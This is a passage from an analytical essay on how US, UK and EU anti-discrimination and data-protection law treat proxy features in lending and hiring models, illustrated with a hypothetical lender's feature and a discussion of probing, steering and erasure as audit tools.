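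Feeney also argued that veteran status was biased because federal policy had largely reserved it for men. On Johnson's historical theory, this would probably make veteran status a proxy for sex. The Court replied that the military's history was "not on trial in this case". It added that intent is "not amenable to calibration", meaning that a purpose either influenced the decision or did not. A high statistical association between F and group B could therefore be evidence of a purpose, but the purpose would still have to be shown.

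### How courts infer a purpose

In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court listed kinds of evidence that can reveal an intent to disadvantage a group, which officials rarely announce. A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for low- and moderate-income housing. The Court started with the refusal's effect on different racial groups. It then considered the historical background, the events before the decision, any departures from the village's usual procedures or criteria, and what officials had said at the time. The challengers lost because the village had applied its ordinary zoning policy. If they had shown that race was a motivating factor, the village could still have won by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

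Occasionally a law's effect is so stark that courts need little other evidence of discriminatory intent. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), black residents of Tuskegee, Alabama, challenged a law that changed the city's boundary from a square to a 28-sided shape. They alleged that the new boundary excluded all but four or five of the city's roughly 400 black voters but no white voters. The Court held that the law, which mentioned only geography, would be unconstitutional if they could prove this.

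The kinds of evidence listed in *Arlington Heights* concern people's decisions, so they are hard to apply to F. If training produced F and nobody noticed, the lender's emails and minutes won't show why F exists. They might show why the lender gave the model the signal of group B, or why it kept the model after seeing the approval rates. An auditor's report could also help show what the lender knew, but under *Feeney* that knowledge alone doesn't prove discriminatory purpose, because the lender may have acted in spite of the harm rather than because of it.

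### When one trait counts as another

The Supreme Court has sometimes treated a rule about one trait as a rule about another. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), Hawaii had let only "Hawaiians" vote for the trustees of a state agency, and defined them as descendants of the people living on the islands in 1778. The state argued that this was a test of ancestry, since descendants of residents of any race qualified. The Court answered, "Ancestry can be a proxy for race. It is that proxy here." It concluded from the definition's purpose and content that Hawaii had used ancestry to define a racial group.

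In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), Justice Scalia wrote that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews". He reasoned that if an activity is an irrational target and mostly one group engages in it, courts can readily presume that targeting it shows hostility towards that group. He did not apply this presumption to blocking access to abortion clinics, because people can oppose abortion for reasons other than hostility to women. A lender that refuses people in district D could similarly cite concerns about repayment, so the presumption would probably not apply.

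In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he reached the ten years of service he needed for his pension to vest. Workers with long service tend to be older, but the Court pointed out that a younger worker can have ten years of service while an older one has just been hired, so firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not necessarily age discrimination. The Court left open the possibility that an employer uses pension status as a proxy for age if it assumes the two are correlated and acts on that assumption.

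*Rice* depended on the purpose of a definition, *Bray* on whether anyone would have an innocent reason to target the activity, and *Hazen Paper* on what the employer supposed. None of these cases was decided by a threshold for correlation. A loan officer who avoids D because he thinks its residents belong to group B fits the description in *Hazen Paper*. Whether a model supposes anything is much less clear, although someone who accepts the representational account might say that it does if F represents group B.

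A court needs no such inference when a rule names the protected trait. In *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery manufacturer barred women from jobs involving lead unless they could show they were unable to have children. The Court treated this as explicit sex discrimination even if the company's aim was to protect future children. If the lender's signal of group B counts as race, the lender can't defend itself by saying it had no ill will.

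### Changing one trait at a time

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained "because of" with a but-for test, in which a court changes one thing at a time and sees whether the outcome changes. It imagined two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and differ only in sex. If the employer fires only the man, his sex is a but-for cause, and the employer has violated Title VII.

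Justice Alito objected in dissent that the two employees also differ in sexual orientation. If the man were instead a woman attracted to women, an employer who fires all gay employees would still fire her. The majority replied that nobody can apply a rule about sexual orientation without taking sex into account. The result of the but-for test therefore depends on what we hold fixed, as it does in the causal accounts of proxies.

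If an employer used F's rule to reject job applicants, the signal would again be a but-for cause for 160 members of group B. Their other trait would also be a but-for cause, but *Bostock* accepts that an event can have several. The 160 people with all three traits could not satisfy the but-for test, but they might rely on a 1991 amendment to Title VII, which requires only that race was a "motivating factor". An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages but is still liable. The motivating-factor standard is not available for age claims, which fall under another statute and require but-for causation.

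*Bostock* also includes a hypothetical that closely resembles F. A job application has a single box for anyone who is either black or Catholic, and the employer rejects everyone who ticks it. The Court had no doubt that this would violate Title VII, even though the employer never learns which description fits a particular applicant. Mixing race with something else therefore doesn't make a rule neutral. But the employer in the hypothetical wrote the rule deliberately and explicitly included race. If the lender deleted the signal and its model relied on district and income, the hypothetical would help only someone who had already shown that one of those traits counts as race.

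### Disparate impact and its alternatives

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court first recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded black workers at a much higher rate, and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work. The Court held that Title VII prohibited the requirements even if the company had not intended to discriminate.

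Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, in the University of Miami Law Review, describes how the burden moves between the parties:

1. The applicant identifies a specific neutral practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
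3. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs without a significant effect on the group, if the employer refused to adopt it.

Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. An applicant could therefore challenge a model as a whole. Otherwise, the requirement to identify a specific practice could be a serious obstacle when a model combines hundreds of inputs.

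The last step is to look for what lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose a similar test applied to the lender, and each of the three traits adds 5 percentage points to a base default rate of 5%. The lender now approves 600 people, of whom 42 (7%) would default. If it ignored the signal and refused only low-income people who live in D, it would approve 760, of whom 66 (8.7%) would default. The approval rate for group B would rise from 20% to 60%, and everyone else's would stay at 86.7%. Whether this is a real alternative depends mostly on whether the lender can make money on the 160 extra loans, which have a default rate of 15%.

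Title VII does not accept business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination. An employer can use an accurate prediction to justify a neutral rule with unequal effects, but not to justify rejecting people because of their race.

### Intention in the July 2025 memorandum

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but it can change which cases the government brings. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment law, to stop using disparate-impact theory.

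The Justice Department then made proxies part of its campaign against diversity programmes. On 29 July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a memorandum warning organisations that receive federal money about "unlawful proxy discrimination". The memorandum's examples include "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting, according to Thompson Grants' *DOJ Memo Defines Federal Stance On Unlawful Discrimination*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the department's definition covers organisations that *intentionally* use neutral criteria as substitutes for protected characteristics. Constangy's *DOJ provides guidance on DEI and unlawful discrimination* gives two alternative conditions: the criteria correlate with or substitute for protected characteristics, or the organisation intends to advantage or disadvantage people based on those characteristics.

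The first condition is narrower in Sullivan & Cromwell's quotation from the memorandum, which requires the organisation to have selected the criteria *because* they correlate. This resembles Prince and Schwarcz's definition of a proxy, except that a person does the selecting. If group B's default rate explains why training produced F, then training in a sense selected F because it correlates with group B, but nobody at the lender did so intentionally.

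The memorandum treats the lender and a local university unevenly, even if both receive federal money. If the university recruits in district D because many residents there belong to group B, the memorandum treats the district as an unlawful proxy. If the lender's model refuses people from D, the memorandum does not prohibit this unless someone at the lender chose the district for its racial composition or meant to disadvantage group B. McDermott's *DOJ's guidance on unlawful discrimination and its DEI implications* notes that the guidance does not change existing law, but advises employers to check whether criteria such as zip code and socioeconomic background serve as proxies.

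### The 2026 credit rule

Since the 1970s, the federal regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a neutral practice with an unequal effect could break the law unless it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that it published on 22 April and that took effect on 21 July.

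The CFPB kept an exception for neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics", if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on those characteristics. A borrower must therefore show both that a criterion works as a proxy and that someone had that intention. The new text does not define "function as proxies". The exception would cover an engineer who chose zip codes to keep out group B, but probably not a model that learned to rely on zip codes, unless someone at the lender used the model to keep out that group.

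The CFPB based its decision mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that antidiscrimination statutes cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits their purpose. Title VII prohibits practices that "otherwise adversely affect" employees, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The credit statute prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, which the CFPB does not read as a reference to consequences.

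Opponents pointed out that the Fair Housing Act's section on property transactions such as mortgages also lacks such wording, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replied that this section includes an exemption for appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. The exemptions in the credit statute, by contrast, concern the direct use of traits such as age and marital status.

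Opponents could also point to half a century of regulation and a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could consider the effects of a creditor's practices. The CFPB gave more weight to the statutory text. Its textual argument is reasonable but not decisive, because it has to explain away a Supreme Court ruling on a similar provision. The CFPB complains that the Court gave little explanation for that ruling.

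Many commenters on the proposal warned that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB answered that proxies and pretexts would remain illegal, and that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and so make it harder to use AI to expand credit. It left the courts to decide whether statistical imbalances alone could establish disparate treatment. It also kept an older comment that credit scoring systems "generally" treat applicants objectively and thus avoid disparate treatment problems. This is a fair description of a simple scorecard whose inputs someone has checked, but a poor guide to a model that may have inferred race from other data.

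Two fair-lending groups and two consultancies sued the CFPB on 27 May 2026 over its final rule on Regulation B. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they call the rule arbitrary and contrary to the statute, and also challenge the appointment of the CFPB's acting director. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. The CFPB's side is due to file the final brief on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects an appeal whoever wins, and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

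### Where disparate impact survives

Job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, because the test is in the statute, but they are less likely to have the federal government's help. The EEOC published guidance on testing hiring algorithms for unequal effects, but Bloomberg Government reports that the guidance was later deleted.

In housing, disparate-impact doctrine rests on *Inclusive Communities*. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulations. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains that this would leave the standards to the courts. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects, since liability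 would survive. A mortgage applicant can therefore bring a disparate-impact claim that a credit card applicant might no longer have under federal law.

Disparate-impact liability has narrowed most for programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers these programmes. The Justice Department's regulations still prohibited unequal effects until the department rescinded those provisions in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

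### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring algorithms shows why it matters which kind of claim a plaintiff can bring. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from Workday, a software firm. He received no offers and sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

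Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reports that in July 2024 the judge dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination by Workday but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. An outsider could hardly have known such facts, and they may not exist if the tools learned any bias from past hiring data.

Workday also argued that it wasn't Mobley's prospective employer. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the judge accepted Workday could be an agent of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to its software.

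In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. There may be millions of them, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday then argued that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts share this view. In March 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the claim on that ground. Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order had changed little.

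None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. If courts accept Workday's reading of the age statute, older applicants will have to prove intent, the issue on which Mobley's other claim failed.

### State definitions of a proxy

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. The California Civil Rights Department's *Comment Regarding Proposed Rule* (2026) opposed HUD's plan for housing. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with" a protected basis. This definition is purely statistical, close to what Tschantz calls capacity, and does not require intent. But the regulations do not specify how close the correlation must be, so F, which raises the odds of belonging to group B sixfold, might or might not qualify as a proxy.

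California's regulations prohibit an employer from using a system or criterion, including a proxy, that discriminates on a protected basis, subject to the usual defences. Using a proxy is not illegal in itself. Evidence that the employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant in a dispute over such discrimination.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected classes, and from using "zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". It does not define "proxy". An employer whose model favours nearby applicants because they tend to stay longer could say that it uses zip codes as a proxy for commuting time. A rejected applicant could answer that, in a segregated city, the model sorts people by race whatever the employer intended. The ban on discriminatory effects may make this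 argument unnecessary in many cases, but a court interpreting the zip code clause would have to decide whether a proxy depends on the employer's purpose or on the correlation between zip code and race.

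## What UK and EU law asks

Under UK and EU law, a rejected applicant can win a direct discrimination claim without proving that anyone meant to disadvantage her. A lender could therefore be liable if its model learned by accident to refuse people because of their race.

The lender would also have few defences against a claim of direct discrimination. It can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim, such as avoiding bad loans. For direct discrimination, courts accept only narrow exceptions, and accuracy is not one of them. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of *Test-Achats* (2011), in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums, even though gender helps to predict claims. The lender can therefore defend its use of F by arguing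 that F predicts default if F is merely correlated with group B, but not if F counts as group B.

### Pension age and electricity meters

The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people who had reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, use its pool for free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam free and he paid 75p. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men, but a majority of the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated against Mr James. They asked whether the council would have treated him the same way but for his sex, and a woman of 61 would not have paid.

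British judges have since explained the case by saying that a criterion counts as the protected attribute if the two correspond exactly. Weerts and colleagues describe this test as requiring that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the attribute, though it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. Among people aged 60 to 64, only men paid. Women under 60 also paid, so the correspondence is exact only if the comparison is limited to people aged 60 to 64.

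The Court of Justice took a different approach in *CHEZ* (2015). An electricity company in Bulgaria usually mounted its meters less than two metres above the ground. In a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, it mounted them six or seven metres up, which it said was because of tampering. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she couldn't read her meter. The Court held that she could be a victim of direct discrimination, since EU law protects anyone treated worse on the ground of ethnic origin, even if the origin isn't theirs. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian authorities, but told them that there was direct discrimination if ethnic origin had determined the company's decision. The company had said in other cases that it thought Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering, and it had raised every customer's meter in the district, whether or not the customer had tampered with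 it.

The meters would not meet the British test, because they also disadvantaged people who weren't Roma. The deciding question in *CHEZ* was why the company had singled out the district. A lender that refuses everyone in district D could therefore be liable under *CHEZ* if it chose D because of group B, however many other people live there.

### Country of birth and "non-Western" origin

*Jyske Finans* (2017) also concerned a lender. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia, applied for a car loan with his partner. The company asked him for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed he was born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. It did not ask his partner, who was born in Denmark. The Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It reasoned that country of birth is only one of several factors that determine ethnic origin, and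 that one cannot presume each state has exactly one ethnic origin.

The Court returned to this reasoning in December 2025, in case C-417/23, on Denmark's public housing law. The law applies to "transformation areas", formerly called "hard ghettos". An area qualifies if, for five years, it has met at least two of four criteria on unemployment, education, crime and income, and more than half its residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Housing associations there must cut the share of public family housing to 40% by 2030, which can mean ending people's leases. Housing associations in areas with the same social problems but fewer "non-Western" residents have no such obligation. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen argued that this was ethnic discrimination.

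The judgment, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab, Afdeling Schackenborgvænge*, works through the criterion in stages:

- The four social criteria do not seem directly linked to ethnic origin, but the 50% threshold seems decisive, because it separates areas that are otherwise comparable.
- Country of birth and parents' nationality are each neutral in isolation. The Danish category is a "complex combination" of them, which may amount to ethnic origin even though it covers many ethnic groups.
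- The documents behind the law can help to show whether it was based on ethnic origin.
- A higher risk of losing one's home can count as less favourable treatment, and it doesn't matter whether a particular tenant is "non-Western".

The Court held that the law discriminates directly if its adoption was based on the ethnic origin of most residents and it treats them worse than people in comparable areas. It left both questions to the Danish courts. Training slides from ERA, an academy of European law, offer some evidence on the first by quoting the legislators' concern that non-Western immigrants "live in isolated enclaves and do not adopt Danish norms and values". If the Danish courts found no direct discrimination, they would still have to consider indirect discrimination. *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that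 they would then ask whether the law pursues social cohesion consistently when it exempts areas that differ only in their residents' origins.

The legal scholars de Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, thought the judgment left very little room for denying that the discrimination was direct. On 23 November 2026, Denmark's Supreme Court nevertheless found no direct discrimination in a separate case, about a housing association in Helsingør that had ended 91 leases to keep its estate from becoming a "hard ghetto". According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*, the judges called the "non-Western" criterion neutral and not a measure of ethnic origin. They said it would not have been direct discrimination even if the association had aimed to cut the share of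 non-Western residents to 50%. They also found no evidence of indirect discrimination, according to B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026).

The Danish ruling is hard to reconcile with the Luxembourg court's reasoning that neutral components can together form an ethnic category. The statute defines "non-Western" country by country, so the criterion is fully visible. Judges could still disagree about whether it is ethnic origin or only correlates with it, just as three engineers can read F's rule in full and give it three different labels.

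### The case for directly discriminatory algorithms

*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, argues that some biased algorithms discriminate directly, because European law doesn't require intention, and that their owners therefore can't rely on the usual justifications. This challenges most writing on algorithmic bias, which has followed American scholarship in treating it as disparate impact.

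They found two routes to this result in the case law. The first is inherent discrimination, where a decision relies on a criterion that is inextricably linked to a protected attribute. In *Dekker* (1990), for example, the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because of her pregnancy was direct sex discrimination. The second is subjective discrimination, where the attribute influenced the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not. *James* fits the first route, and much of the evidence in *CHEZ* concerned the second.

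The subjective route is hard to extend to models. Judges usually infer a person's reasons from the facts of the case, and they have never developed a test that an engineer could apply to a network. Someone who accepts the representational account of proxies might look for an internal feature that represents race, but no court has adopted that idea. The three authors therefore focused on inherent discrimination when they wrote the 2024 framework with Hilde Weerts.

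### Capacity and use

Weerts and colleagues adopt Tschantz's distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use and give each term a legal meaning. A feature has proxy capacity if it is inextricably linked to the protected attribute. (Sharma's statistical measure, also called proxy capacity, is much less demanding.) Proxy use occurs if the feature significantly influenced a worse outcome for the claimant, even if it was not the only or main cause.

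Weerts and colleagues conclude from the cases that capacity requires a deterministic link, not just a strong correlation. The link can be tested with the usual but-for question. For example, a pregnant employee would not be pregnant but for her sex. Where same-sex couples cannot marry, a credit model that rewards marriage discriminates by sexual orientation, because a gay applicant would be able to marry but for that orientation. The link may hold only for a subgroup, as with men aged 60 to 64. It may also require several inputs together, which they call a complex proxy. If a boys' school began admitting girls in a certain year, having attended the school and being over a certain age may together reveal a person's sex, though neither does alone.

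Weerts and colleagues illustrate the first step with the Adult data. The column "relationship" has a mutual information of only 0.271 with sex, on a scale from 0 to 1. But 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband" are men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 recorded as "wife" are women. These values are also defined by sex, so they almost certainly have capacity. All 23 people born in Laos are recorded as "Asian-Pacific Islander", but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept this link. The sample is small, and after *Jyske Finans* a country of birth doesn't establish an ethnic origin.

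The second step excludes features that were only part of the background. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their relationship ended. She would not have been in that relationship but for her sex, yet the tribunal held that the breakdown was the reason for her dismissal.

### Applying both steps to F

In the invented example, the lender's model takes the signal of group B as an input. The signal matches group B exactly, so it has capacity even under the British test. It also has use, because the lender would have approved 160 rejected members of the group without it. The auditor can report direct discrimination against these 160 people without deciding what F represents.

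F fires for 80 people outside group B, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the group across all 1,000 applicants. Pension age didn't correspond exactly to sex across all ages either, but it did between 60 and 64. Similarly, among applicants who have exactly one of the other two traits, F fires for all 160 members of group B and for none of the 160 others.

The other 240 refusals are harder to classify.

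| Refused applicants | Number | Was the refusal because of group B? |
|---|---|---|
| Group B and one other trait | 160 | Yes; without the signal, the lender would have approved them |
| All three traits | 160 | Unclear; the lender would have refused them anyway |
| District D and low income only | 80 | Only if F itself counts as group B |

Claims by people with all three traits fail the but-for test, but a court that looks for a significant influence might accept them. The 80 people outside group B have a claim only if their refusal, like the Bulgarian shopkeeper's treatment, was because of an attribute they don't have. Their claim therefore depends on whether F wrongly classified them as members of group B, which the auditor can't determine by counting.

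She might also struggle to identify the criterion, because she can split F in several ways. If she separates the 320 members of group B for whom F fires from the other 80 people, the first part corresponds exactly to group B, and all 320 have a claim. If she separates the residents of D instead, only the part that fires for 80 poor members of group B who live elsewhere corresponds exactly to group B. A legal test for capacity therefore has to specify which parts of a model count as criteria.

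The first step becomes the main obstacle if the lender deletes the signal. Group B makes up 60% of D's residents and two thirds of its low-income residents. Neither proportion is close to an exact correspondence, so a British court would probably treat the refusals as indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify. A claimant could argue under *CHEZ* that ethnic origin had determined the choice of criteria. But if the criteria came from training, there may be no decision of the kind the Court had in mind.

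### Objections to the framework

Weerts and colleagues admit that no court has explicitly required a deterministic link, and one of their examples counts against such a requirement. In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice held that an employer's ban on all visible political, philosophical or religious signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. Someone might wear a large sign for political reasons, so a ban on large signs also disadvantages people outside the protected group.

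A deterministic test could also be useless for most learned features, because they rarely match a protected group exactly. Taken literally, the test would not treat "husband" as a proxy for being male if even one woman were recorded as a husband. A company could escape liability by making its proxy include a few people outside the group. Weerts and colleagues avoid this result for "husband" by supplementing the numbers with the causal explanation that the person would have been recorded differently but for their sex.

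That explanation may cover too many cases. A woman from group B could say that she would not live in D but for her race, because landlords elsewhere turned her away. If a court accepted her claim, much indirect discrimination would become direct, and lenders could no longer justify their rules. To reject it, the court would need a reason to treat her address differently from a headscarf. One possible reason is that many people outside group B live in D, but that depends on counting people again. The but-for question also assumes that we can vary someone's race while holding other things fixed, which Kohler-Hausmann disputes. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge this objection but follow the courts.

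De Vries and Ganty argue that the courts' approach is too narrow. In the Danish housing judgment, the court repeated that a single trait such as nationality or country of birth can never establish ethnic origin by itself. But people often discriminate on the basis of one trait, such as a surname or skin colour, because it marks someone as belonging to a group. A government could exploit the rule by basing a policy on a single unprotected trait. If F combined birthplace, language and religion, it would be easier to treat as ethnic origin than if it used birthplace alone, even if birthplace alone predicted ethnicity better.

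The framework is still useful for its limited purpose. Weerts and colleagues offer it to claimants and developers as a way of finding the clearest cases, and they warn against treating a pass as proof that a model doesn't discriminate. It easily identifies the lender's use of the signal, but it helps much less with an internal feature that a network computes from hundreds of inputs, because testing for use then requires knowing which changes to the feature's activity correspond to a change of race. Weerts and colleagues describe a similar problem with photographs, where an auditor can find the pixels that affect a prediction without knowing whether the model responds to skin colour or to something else in the same part of the image.

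### When data reveal ethnicity

Even before anyone makes a decision, Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It gives similar protection to data about health and sexual orientation. An organisation therefore needs to know whether Article 9 also covers data that merely allow someone to infer ethnicity.

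The Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 (2022) that publishing data from which a reader might deduce someone's sexual orientation amounts to processing sensitive data, even if the data doesn't state it. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An official website published parts of these declarations, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. The point is settled in EU law, but the judgment doesn't bind British courts, as it came after the United Kingdom had left the EU.

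The judgment concerned sexual orientation, but its reasoning should extend to ethnic origin, since Article 9 expressly covers data "revealing" it. The value of F for a named applicant is probably personal data, because it is information about her. Whether it reveals her ethnicity is less certain. If F fires, the probability that she belongs to group B rises from 40% to 80%, and the Court has not said how probable an inference must be for the data to count as revealing.

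If 80% is enough, Article 9 would apply even if the lender labelled F "income", because the law would depend on what someone could deduce from F, not on what F represents. But the same reasoning might cover most surnames and an address in D, which raises the probability to 60%. Nearly every loan file would then contain sensitive data. To avoid this, a court could limit Article 9 to cases where the lender used the data to infer ethnicity, or at least meant to. The first test would bring back the dispute about what F represents, and the second would require proof of intention, which European discrimination law does not.

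An auditor who trains a probe to predict group B from the model's activity is deliberately inferring ethnicity, so her legal position is clearer than the lender's. She would probably need an exception to Article 9, and the EU AI Act provides one for some efforts to detect bias.

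## Can tests on a model's internals single out one reading?

Suppose the auditor has found an exception that lets her infer ethnicity, and the lender gives her full access to its model. She can read any number inside it, change that number and rerun the decision. She can learn a lot about how F works from these tests, but each supports a narrower claim than people often draw from it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, and judged that readers could take roughly half of the claims to assert more than the evidence supported.

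For the calculations that follow, we assume that the lender's model gives an applicant one point for each of the three traits and that F fires at two points or more.

### Probes and steering

A successful probe shows that information about an attribute is present, which may be unsurprising. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how well one yes-or-no fact predicts another, without access to a model's activity. The AUC is 1/2 + |β|/2, where β is the difference between the two groups' rates. The lender's refusal rates differ by 66.7 percentage points, so knowing only whom it refused is enough to predict membership of group B with an AUC of 0.83. A higher AUC from a probe means it detects information about the group beyond the decision itself. A probe on F can't exceed 0.83, because the decision always follows F.

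A probe may also detect information that the model doesn't use. The 2026 paper *Decodability is Not Causality* examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Removing the internal features that best matched the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour only slightly more than a third as often as removing features chosen partly by how they activate.

Steering shows that a direction can change the output. If the auditor adds one point to every applicant's total, F fires for everyone with at least one trait, and refusals rise from 400 to 640. She might have found this direction by comparing group B with other applicants, or residents of D with nonresidents, but the added point has the same effect either way. Steering can also create states that no real applicant could produce. For example, the lender would now refuse the 80 members of group B who have neither of the other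 traits, as if their one trait counted twice.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) explains why the same problem arises in large models. Steering, or pushing the model's internal numbers by a small amount α along a direction v, changes the output by roughly αJv, where the matrix J gives each output's sensitivity to each internal number. If another direction w has no effect on the output (Jw = 0), then steering along v + w has the same effect as steering along v. Large models usually have infinitely many such directions w.

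They also extracted directions for five traits, such as politeness, from two language models, using two methods. For sentiment in one model, the two directions were partly opposed (cosine −0.54), yet a classifier found little difference between the steered outputs. This isn't conclusive, because two opposed directions would also look equivalent if neither had much effect. The algebra is more convincing, but it covers only additions that the rest of the model ignores, so it doesn't show that a direction for race and a direction for income would be interchangeable.

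### Erasing the signal

Erasure shows that the output depended on something the auditor removed. Suppose she erases the signal of group B by setting it to "absent" for everyone. F then fires only for the 240 people who live in D and have low incomes, of whom 160 belong to group B. The group's refusal rate falls from 80% to 40%, while the rate for everyone else stays at 13.3%, so the gap falls from 66.7 to 26.7 percentage points.

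This proves that the model depends on the signal, but not that F meant race. If the auditor instead sets everyone's address to somewhere outside D, the gap between residents of D and other applicants also falls from 66.7 to 26.7 points. Testing income gives the same result. If an auditor tests only the label she already suspects, erasure will appear to confirm it.

The size of the effect also depends on what replaces the signal. If the auditor sets the signal to "present" for everyone, the gap for group B falls only to 40 points. If she gives each applicant the signal value of another applicant chosen at random, the average gap is 32 points. All three methods remove the link between the signal and the applicant.

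In real models, the choice of replacement values can reverse the conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small language model on questions that required choosing between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. The neurons were active at nearly the same level for every question, so the model needed that activity even though it apparently carried no information about the particular question. An auditor who had only zeroed the neurons might have concluded that they represented a particular city, such as Paris.

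Auditors may also try to erase an attribute from the activity as a whole. LEACE, a common method, changes the activity as little as possible while making its average the same for both groups, so that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess on the data used to fit LEACE. Applied to F alone, it would replace F with a constant, the only way to equalise the averages of a single number, and so erase district and income along with group B.

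He and colleagues prove that a related conflict arises whenever a protected attribute is associated with the outcome the model predicts. Suppose an engineer makes the feature's average activity the same for group B and everyone else, both among repayers and among defaulters. Let m₁ be the average for repayers and m₀ the average for defaulters, and let β be the difference between the two groups' repayment rates. The overall gap between the groups' averages is then β(m₁ − m₀). If β isn't zero, the engineer can close this gap only by making m₁ equal to m₀, which removes the average difference that a linear model would use to predict repayment.

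"We erased race" can therefore mean that race was erased across all applicants or within each outcome. The first may leave race detectable among people with the same outcome, and the second leaves whatever can be inferred about race from the outcome itself. In chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that classifiers could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis after the first kind of erasure.

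### Swapping activity between applicants

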